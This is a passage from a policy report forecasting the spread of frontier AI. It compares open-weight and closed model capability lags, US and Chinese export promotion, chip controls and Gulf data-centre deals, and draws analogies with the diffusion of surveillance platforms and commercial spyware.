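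| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag for a single model can vary fourfold depending on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses an Artificial Analysis index, gives 2.2 months. AISI's short hacking tasks give five months, and CAISI's benchmarks give eight.

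Much of this variation comes from whether the test questions are public. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on very similar tasks, which raises its score more than its general ability. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Another possible explanation is that testers run open-weight models badly. To keep private questions secret, they often run the model through an outside hosting company, whose errors can lower its scores. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check. CAISI is a government agency that might prefer to find American models ahead, so it is also reassuring that it committed to its benchmarks in advance.

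The measured lag also depends on the mix of subjects in the index. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's maths tests, so an index weighted towards maths would make the lag look shorter.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. The online tracker shows the lag falling from 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The two starting points are a month apart, but R1 came out between them and cut the lag to about four months, so much of the decline in the tracker happened in that month.

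Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open-weight models need to catch up halves with each era of AI. By their count, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the "reasoning" era. For the current era of "agents", models that carry out long tasks on a computer, they count 4.8 months from Opus 4.5, or 6 months from GPT-5.2.

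This is weak evidence that the lag has halved, because it covers only three eras and depends on which model starts each one. Starting an era with o1-preview would eliminate the improvement, since an open-weight model matched it on Raschka's index after only 4.3 months. AISI has the best evidence for a shorter lag because it compared models over time on a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks cover only hacking.

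### What benchmark scores leave out

A model can reach a new capability long before it is reliable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated network, in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker with ten tries would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

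On another test, the best closed models wrote attacks that could run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 managed none. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that open-weight models were already closing the gap.

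Everyday usefulness is harder to measure. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they prefer Fable for their own work. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. If so, the lag in practical work may be longer than even private benchmarks show.

Counting from release dates also leaves out the time a developer had a capability before selling it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days to release Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 another 175 days later, which would be 289 days, or more than nine months, after Anthropic finished training. This matters more for how much warning the leading companies get than for when outsiders catch up.

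### How capabilities spread

Paid services spread capabilities fastest, because customers anywhere the developer allows can use a model on the day it comes out. Open-weight models often start this way too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, 12 days before the date it had promised for the weights. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Companies can therefore delay publishing weights, or choose not to publish them for their next model, and forecasters should allow for that.

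Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use. AISI notes that users can also often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI rarely needed to do this in its own tests. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply asked again.

Distillation helps companies build competing models. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar responses. This saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. But it can only transfer abilities that appear in those answers, so it works poorly for anything the stronger model refuses to do.

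The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support allegations of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Weak hacking results fit that accusation because Anthropic's public services block many hacking requests, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. Interconnects AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success: the company is very good at this work, and its researchers have been building such models since 2021. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their catching up comes from distillation.

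Published research lets companies copy methods without copying another model's answers. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes how Z.ai adapted DeepSeek's "sparse attention" for GLM-5.2. This technique reduces computing by having the model focus on selected parts of a long text instead of comparing every part with every other. Both companies publish weights and technical reports, so each can borrow from the other, although Z.ai did not disclose GLM-5.2's training data.

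Falling prices spread a capability to people who already had access but couldn't afford to use it much. An attempt at The Last Ones with the full token budget cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. Openness explains only part of the saving. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The strongest open-weight models are also no longer especially cheap. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

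The hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Storing each weight less precisely makes a model smaller. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with one byte per weight instead of two, which halves the memory, and found no significant loss of quality. But the most capable open-weight models have kept growing. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the newest Kimi model has 3 trillion parameters. A small ministry might therefore wait months for the weights of a frontier-level model and up to a year for a version its own computers can run.

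### Who uses AI, and which models

About 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's estimates for 147 economies. The share rose one percentage point from the first quarter, after rising 1.5 points the quarter before. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports that the highest shares were 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. Thailand was at 13.4%. South Korea had the largest increase, from 37.1% to 40.6%.

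The gap between rich and poor countries is widening. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts AI adoption among working-age people at 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. If both averages weight people equally, about four fifths of working-age people live in the South, and they make up roughly two thirds of all users, which a map of national percentages would not show.

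Microsoft makes these estimates by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Those countries are among the most important for proliferation forecasts.

Data on which models people use are patchier. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models handled 86.7 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens (pieces of text) processed, and American models handled 19 trillion. The report doesn't identify the models that handled the remaining 39%.

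OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market because many customers buy directly from the developer. Figures from Cloutier and colleagues imply that OpenAI's own service for developers was handling about 140 trillion tokens a week by the end of March, over seven times what all American models handled on OpenRouter in October. Chinese models are popular with developers who use OpenRouter, but this doesn't show that they lead worldwide.

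Evidence on downloaded models supports the same conclusion. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports on 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, and 35.9% on American models. Nearly all the Chinese share came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen is not the most capable open-weight family, so these developers evidently cared about things other than capability, such as size, cost or ease of modification. The lag at the frontier is therefore a poor guide to which models most people build on.

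### Companies that train frontier models

A country with high AI use is not necessarily a producer of AI. The United States ranks only 21st in Microsoft's data, with 33% of working-age people using AI, but it has most of the leading developers. Epoch AI's index lets us count the companies at different distances from the top score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in the index's May 2026 data, at 159.

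| Distance from the top score | Approximate time at 14 points a year | Companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 4 months | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | United States |
| Up to 8 points | 7 months | The same four and Moonshot | United States, China |
| Up to 14 points | 12 months | The same five and Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI | United States, China |

These counts are minimums because Epoch scores only models with enough public test results. The boundaries are also approximate. Moonshot qualifies for the middle row by a quarter of a point, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

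More companies have come close to the frontier since then. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind in December, and Franzen lists a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi among the leaders that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook. Both are large companies from the two countries that already had frontier developers.

The distribution of computing power helps explain why. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, and some of that may belong to American companies with data centres abroad.

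## How do governments promote or restrict the spread of AI?

The US government helps American companies sell AI abroad and decides which foreigners may use American chips. China has fewer chips to sell, but its companies give away many of the best open-weight models. Neither country is known to lend money for AI on the scale that China has lent for police platforms, although the United States has set up most of what it would need to do so.

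### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching a programme to promote exports of American AI. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the programme aims to make the United States the world's supplier of AI and to counter China's technological influence. Companies form groups that offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department selects a package, American officials present it to foreign buyers.

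Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described a delayed and sometimes confused rollout. Applications opened in April 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 by early July. The department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 substituted for "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.)

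Designated packages get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Foreign customers still have to choose and pay for a package, so counting the 33 designations as exports would repeat the mistake of counting memoranda as working police platforms. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering a full package, which should produce more contracts to count.

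Some of those contracts would have happened without the programme. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had recommended spending public money only on exports that the private market would not deliver, especially in "swing markets" where companies may invest too little. Applying that test requires evidence of what buyers do when they are refused help, and this kind of evidence is missing for surveillance loans.

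### American export credit

The closest American counterpart to China Eximbank is the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM). It offers direct loans, insurance and loan guarantees, under which EXIM promises to repay a commercial bank if the borrower doesn't. Like China's tied loans, this financing must support purchases from the lending country's exporters.

EXIM (2026) launched an AI financing initiative in May, promising "potentially billions" without committing a specific sum. Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reported that insurance or guarantees could cover purchases such as cloud systems, and that foreign data centres could receive long-term loans. The initiative also relaxes the rules on American content for technology designated by the Commerce Department, which matters because AI hardware contains many foreign parts. On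 its page about the initiative, EXIM cites more than $80 million in extra support, about a third more than before, which implies a deal that would otherwise have received roughly $240 million.

Such credit supports a data centre in Côte d'Ivoire. EXIM's *Export-Import Bank of the United States Board of Directors Approves* (2025) announced a $66 million guarantee for the project, with equipment from Cybastion, a small company in Washington. EXIM said the deal displaced Chinese competition and was the first data centre it had supported in sub-Saharan Africa. In May 2026 EXIM (2026) gave Cybastion a "deal of the year" award, although the centre was still unfinished.

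The guarantee is three times the median price of a surveillance AI deal, but it probably shouldn't count as frontier AI, because EXIM describes the centre as a hub for the government's digital systems. That could mean tax records and email rather than large models. On the same day, EXIM approved a guarantee almost seven times as large for locomotive kits in Kazakhstan.

EXIM could lend much more. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the bank is using about $34 billion of its $135 billion legal ceiling. The unused $101 billion is nearly 50 times what the 11 African countries in the Institute of Development Studies survey spent on surveillance. But this capacity has to cover every kind of export, and EXIM might lose it. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 Congress had not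 yet decided whether to extend the bank's mandate or close it.

### Data-centre deals in the Gulf

The Gulf states can buy chips without cheap credit, but they need permission from the United States, which has set conditions for granting it. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. Under a tied loan, the seller's country finances the purchase, whereas the UAE pays for its own equipment and also invests in the United States.

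| Country | What has been announced | Most concrete part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres | First 200 megawatts (MW), 4% of the total | Still expected, not yet running, in late October |
| Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | 84 MW with Nvidia, about 1% of the total | A plan, announced in October |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips | Agreement to authorise exports through 2028 | Signed in November |

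The Emirati project is the furthest along. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42, an Emirati AI company, as leader of the group that would build and pay for it. The first gigawatt, expected to cost $30 billion, has been under construction since 2025. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* shows that the first 200 MW was not yet running in late October 2026. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and officials now expect to spread the project's later phases over several sites. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

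In Saudi Arabia the developer is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report, says Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the planned 84 MW of AI computing capacity is for an unnamed American customer.

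The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a similar split, with up to 200,000 chips reserved for data centres that American companies run and up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company. Both must meet rules on physical security, remote access and checks on customers. The department values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". At Woodward and Rogoyski's price of $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000-chip cluster, 300,000 chips would cost only $9 billion to $15 billion, so the official figure may be too high or based on more expensive chips.

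Chips located in Doha are therefore not necessarily under Qatar's control. If an American company operates them for American customers, Qatar gains rent and perhaps a faster connection, but little capability that it could keep after a dispute with the United States. QAI's share is more significant because a cluster of 100,000 chips would be large enough to train a frontier model, if Qatar could find the researchers and all the chips arrived.

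### Chinese loans and Huawei chips

China still lends for police systems, as its March 2026 loan to Guinea shows. It is much harder to tell whether China also lends for data centres that run large models. AidData's records stop in 2023, before most governments had considered buying such a facility, and announcements of "AI cooperation" often don't include a sum. Forecasters should therefore treat the amount of Chinese lending for these data centres as unknown rather than zero.

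Huawei has the engineers, government contacts and experience with Chinese state finance to sell AI data centres much as it sold safe cities, but its supply of chips is limited. Epoch AI noted in November 2026 that Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and that its best ones use energy less efficiently. Chinese developers also want these chips, so exporting them leaves fewer for Chinese companies. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial traffic for one of its models.

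Announcements of Huawei chip exports call for the same caution as the Gulf plans. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national project with 3,000 Ascend processors, and that the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later. Even all 3,000 would have been only 1% of the number of chips in Qatar's allowance.

### Open-weight models as a subsidy

Chinese companies can spread AI without lending money, because they publish the weights of their models. Suppose a model costs $300 million to develop. If China Eximbank lent that amount on the terms of the Philippine loan, one government would receive the equivalent of a gift of about $125 million. If the developer publishes the model instead, every government can have a copy, at no extra cost to the developer.

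Each user of an open model gains the money it saves by not paying for a closed one. A ministry that would have spent $5 million a year on a closed model, and can run an open one for $3 million, gains $2 million a year. This gain involves no debt, tender or loan agreement in a government gazette, so the methods used to find Huawei's projects would not detect it. Downloads leave some trace, as in South Korea, but they don't show which ministries use a model or how much they save.

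It is less clear that the subsidy comes from the Chinese state. Some of the state's support for AI companies presumably reaches foreign users through free models. But the companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, such as attracting developers and selling access to the same models. Amazon gives away the weights of Ergo too. Unlike a lender, a company that publishes weights can't choose who benefits or require them to buy anything from it.

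When model weights are free, governments still have to pay for hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimate for a government's own facility is in the same range as the loans for police platforms in Guinea and Ghana. Open release can remove the need for a loan to buy the model, but poorer governments may still want one for the building and the chips.

### Chip controls

The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies based in China when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have extended licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage in deals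 with individual countries.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, targets this practice. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country on a US list. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the listed countries are under American arms embargoes. The rule adds Macau to them, and it also covers a data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips arrive.

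The rule leaves several gaps. Officials will decide applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Enforcement will also depend on whether data centres in places like Johor can find out who ultimately owns their customers.

Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because the bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to divert chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report what they do, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the licence a Malaysian company would need. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* argues that promoting American AI abroad can serve national security. In these five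 countries, a security rule also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

The US government has also permitted large sales to China itself. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials approved the licences for these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The total is almost three times Qatar's allowance. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many China received.

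### The distillation advisory

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The advisory does not ban anything. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

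Any effect has to come mainly from American developers, who can close accounts and block suspicious requests. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both the government and these companies as clamping down. How much this matters depends on how much Chinese developers relied on distillation, which is disputed. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

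### Are the restrictions working?

The clearest early effect is on finance. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that banks have been examining borrowers more closely and delaying plans to share out loans for Asian data centres, because some of the builders may not get licences. This happened within three weeks of the rule taking effect. The risk of refusal is enough to make lenders cautious, because a data centre without chips can't repay its debts.

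Effects on models are harder to establish. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that the new rule and tighter blocks on distillation are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But the article appeared only a week after the rule took effect, when existing customers still had most of their 90 days left. Any delay so far is more likely due to earlier shortages of computing power, the distillation blocks or ordinary technical problems than to the rule.

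Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This prediction is about an extreme case, and Moonshot has a reason to emphasise the harm. If each release matches the closed models of two months earlier, then with six months between releases, the capability lag rises from two months to eight before the next model appears, and averages five. With 12 months between releases, it rises from two months to 14 and averages eight.

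The lag for the best open-weight model would grow by less than those three months if other companies, such as Amazon, which does not depend on rented chips in Malaysia, released comparable open-weight models in the meantime. The lag could grow by more if Moonshot's models also became weaker because it lacked computing power.

Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, so the gap is better explained by a lack of chips. The comparison covers only two sites and doesn't separate the effect of American export controls from that of Nvidia's long head start. Still, it makes the controls look more consequential than the sanctions on camera makers, because those companies kept increasing their output. Yet Chinese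 companies have kept their open-weight models within months of the frontier, so the chip shortage seems to limit how many such models they can train and serve more than whether they can train one at all.

### Will there be a lending programme like the one for safe cities?

A programme of that size would not be hard to finance. EXIM could guarantee the full cost of the 11 African countries' surveillance systems with about 2% of its unused capacity. It can now support individual deals, and it already presents its credit as a way to displace Chinese suppliers. If EXIM finances a data centre in one West African country, China Eximbank has a reason to finance one in a neighbouring country, with Huawei as the contractor. Many governments also want their data on computers they control, which neither a foreign subscription nor a free download provides.

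But private lenders are already eager to finance AI. Khan (2026), in *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class*, reports a $500 billion funding pool from large financial companies, nearly four times EXIM's legal ceiling. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, reports a form of vendor financing in which Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of credit for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, where it will be the only chip supplier. Private lenders will favour rich customers, however, so private lending weakens the case for state loans to the Gulf more than the case for state loans to Guinea.

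Chips also make poor collateral for a long loan. The Philippine loan deferred all principal for seven years. On those terms, a government would still owe the full price of its AI chips when they were badly out of date, whereas the poles, cables and buildings of a police platform would still be useful. Lenders could offer shorter terms, but the yearly payments would be higher and fewer poor countries could afford them. And as long as chips are scarce, sellers have little need to attract buyers with cheap credit.

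Governments also need loans less for frontier AI than for surveillance systems. A camera network requires physical equipment, but a ministry can subscribe to a frontier model or rent a server to run an open one. State lending for government data centres will probably reach the cost of Africa's safe-city systems within a few years, since a handful of large projects would be enough. This lending is much less likely to determine how many countries use frontier AI.

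## Which patterns carry over to frontier AI?

A pattern from the surveillance trade should recur with frontier AI only if its cause is also present. State loans, for example, mattered because police platforms are expensive to install, which is also true of data centres but not of AI subscriptions. The comparison has to treat paid services and open-weight models separately, because in some ways they differ from each other as much as either differs from a camera network.

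| Feature | Police platform | Frontier model as a paid service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | High, since each city needs its own equipment | Customers get no copy | Almost nothing |
| Installation | Months or years | An account | None on rented servers, but years for a new data centre |
| Running cost | Repairs, power and staff, however little police use it | A fee for each use | Server rent, or chips, power and engineers |
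| Dependence on the vendor | High for software, often high for repairs | Complete | Low, except for better models later |
| Obsolescence | Several years | The developer replaces the model | Newer models overtake it within months, but it still works |
| Producers | 36 exporting countries, counting all surveillance AI | Mostly the United States | Mostly China, with some American companies |
| Visibility of purchases | Partial | Low | Very low, except for data centres |
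| Withdrawing access | Slow and partial | Immediate | Impossible |
| Skill needed | Technicians, operators and detectives | Little to start, more to use it well | Engineers, or a hosting company |

A model file is cheap to copy in both AI columns, and people who expect AI to spread quickly usually start from that fact. But outsiders benefit directly only if the developer publishes the file. A company that sells a service keeps the file, and each new customer adds to the load on its chips. If it has only enough chips for ten million heavy users, the next one has to wait or pay more.

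### Patterns that should carry over

Production of frontier AI will probably stay concentrated while its use spreads. Surveillance companies can spread a large development cost over many customers, who don't need to understand the technology to use it. The same is true of frontier AI, where development costs more and scarce chips are a further barrier. The surveillance trade data include almost four importing countries for each exporting one, and the ratio for frontier AI is likely to be more lopsided. Catching up with the leading developers has become cheaper, but so far the newcomers have also been American or Chinese.

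Demand should also jump after shocks. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, probably because a crisis frees up money and weakens objections. A wave of cyberattacks or a war could raise demand for frontier AI in the same way. There is little direct evidence yet on how governments' AI purchases respond to such events, so this prediction relies only on that proposed mechanism.

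A crisis might increase the use of frontier AI without increasing the number of countries that use it, because a ministry that already pays for a model can use it more. The number of countries that possess a model is more likely to change, plausibly after a supply interruption like the US order that cut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A government that relied on those models now has a reason to keep an open-weight model on its own servers, even a weaker one. Forecasts of possession should therefore allow for several governments acquiring models at once.

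Buyers should still be able to replace a supplier that refuses to sell. This worked in surveillance because several companies made similar products. It should work in AI if only one company refuses, since four American developers were within about four months of one another in May 2026. Changing models is also easier than changing police platforms. The customer has to connect its software to a different service and check that the results are good enough, but doesn't have to replace cameras or retrain control room staff.

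However, all four developers are subject to the same government. An order covering all of them would leave foreign customers with open-weight models several months behind. If the lag is six months, a country that loses access in January can still use models about as capable as the leaders' were the previous July. A forecast should therefore give very little weight to one company's refusal. It should treat a restriction on all American developers as a delay about as long as the capability lag, or longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

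The gap between having a technology and using it should also persist, because much of it comes from limits within the buyer's organisation. Suppose a tax office's ten auditors complete 500 audits a year in total. An AI model that finds 5,000 suspicious tax returns instead of 1,000 may help them choose better cases, but they will still complete about 500 audits unless the model also speeds up the audits. Forecasters should therefore expect heavy, routine use to come well after access, as they should have for police platforms.

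### Patterns that should differ

Access to frontier AI should spread much faster than surveillance technology did. Police platforms took an estimated 8 to 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% of their adoption ceiling, partly because governments had to hold tenders, find the money and install equipment. Governments that use a model through a paid service avoid most of this, so forecasts of use should be in weeks or months after a model's release rather than years. A government can possess an open-weight model almost as quickly if it rents servers that it controls. The surveillance record is a better guide only when a government insists on building its own data centre.

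Governments should also need fewer loans for frontier AI than for surveillance technology. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A thousand such tasks would cost roughly $6,000 or $15,000, which a ministry could pay from its ordinary budget, while a typical surveillance contract costs over $20 million. Renting also suits a product that goes out of date quickly. But a ministry that misses its payments can lose the service at once, so poor governments may start and stop using AI more often than they did with cameras.

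Surveillance technology and frontier AI differ most in how easily suppliers can recall them. A company that wants to disable a police platform can withhold parts and updates, but many of the cameras will keep working for a while. An AI developer can shut down a paid service within a day, but AISI warns that published weights can never be withdrawn.

Forecasts of how many countries use a frontier model should have a different shape from forecasts of how many possess one. The logistic curve for police platforms can only rise because it counts first adoptions. But the number of countries using a closed model can fall to zero overnight, so a forecast of use should include some probability of a sudden drop. That probability should be close to zero in a forecast of possession, because a government that has the model's weights can keep them.

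Outsiders will probably see a smaller share of AI adoption than of surveillance technology adoption. An official can subscribe to a model or download one without issuing a public tender or installing equipment on the street. Counts based on public documents are therefore likely to be too low, and forecasters' ranges should extend further above those counts than below them. Data centres are easier to find because they need land, power and often an export licence.

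### Testing the reasoning on commercial spyware

Commercial spyware is a useful test because it is surveillance sold as software. It lets a government remotely read the messages on someone's phone or listen through its microphone. It needs no street equipment, and the vendor can copy it at almost no cost. If these features matter as much as the comparison suggests, spyware should have spread faster than police platforms, with less state financing and less dependence on the vendor.

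The main evidence comes from *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023), which uses a global inventory the pair compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. They found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. (Police use forensics tools to copy the contents of seized phones.) Their data description, *Global Inventory of Commercial Spyware & Digital Forensics*, lists research groups and major newspapers as its sources, so the inventory misses purchases that nobody exposed.

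The prediction about speed fails. Spyware reached 74 known governments in about twelve years, and Chinese police platforms reached 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. The spyware inventory doesn't give a purchase year for each government, so it can't support a growth curve. The increase from 65 governments in Feldstein's 2020 edition to 74 isn't a growth rate either, because the newer edition includes forensics tools and draws on more reporting. About five of the 74 governments appear only as customers of forensics companies.

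Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides two later figures for the number of countries that have bought spyware, based partly on classified intelligence. The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns* gives the 2023 figure, and SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) reports that the total had risen to around 100 by April 2026. On a logistic curve, going from 80 to 100 countries in three years implies a growth rate (r) of 0.19 a year if the ceiling is 150 countries, or 0.14 if it is 195. Both are less than half the rate of about 0.4 for police platforms.

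That comparison exaggerates the difference. Both NCSC figures are rounded, and a ceiling of 120 would raise the rate to 0.31. The spread of police platforms also seems to have slowed after 2019, at least in Africa. But there is no sign that spyware spread faster.

Individual vendors' figures fit the same pattern. The Italian company Hacking Team had products in use in 41 countries at its peak in 2015. The Israeli company NSO Group, which was founded in 2010 and sells the Pegasus spyware, had 60 customers in 40 countries according to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). Feldstein had found Huawei's surveillance technology in at least 50 countries by 2019, even though Huawei had to ship and install equipment.

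The likely explanation is that spyware vendors keep control of the copies. NSO Group licenses Pegasus, limits how often a customer can use it, and had a list of more than 55 countries it would not sell to. It reported rejecting about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals on human rights grounds in the year to April 2021. Critics doubt that its standards are high. One quoted in The Record points out that Israel approved sales to Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan. But even loose controls can slow the spread if every new customer needs both a contract and an export licence.

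Free copies can spread without a vendor willing to sell. Feldstein and Kot describe a hacking group in Pakistan that downloaded a spying tool from the code-sharing site GitHub and modified it slightly. Such tools are much less capable than Pegasus, but advanced tools can also spread beyond their original users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of tools for breaking into iPhones that a surveillance company's customer was using in February 2025. A suspected Russian espionage group had the same tools by that summer, and criminals operating from China had them by the end of the year. Google doesn't know how they passed from one group to the next.

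For AI, this suggests that cheap copying speeds up the spread of a model only when people outside the company that developed it can make the copies. Forecasts should still assume that open-weight models will spread quickly. Forecasts for closed models should depend more on whom developers and the US government allow to buy access, especially to hacking capabilities.

### Spyware's finance, vendors and obsolescence

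As predicted, spyware spread with less visible state finance. Feldstein and Kot describe only a few purchases made with outside money. The US Central Intelligence Agency bought Pegasus for Djibouti, and a European Union fund for Africa helped Niger acquire equipment for intercepting mobile phones, a related technology. Low prices alone don't explain the lack of loans. Chile's investigative police paid €2.2 million for their spyware, but Estonia made a down payment of $30 million for Pegasus, more than the median price of a surveillance AI deal. This result is tentative because secrecy could be hiding some state finance.

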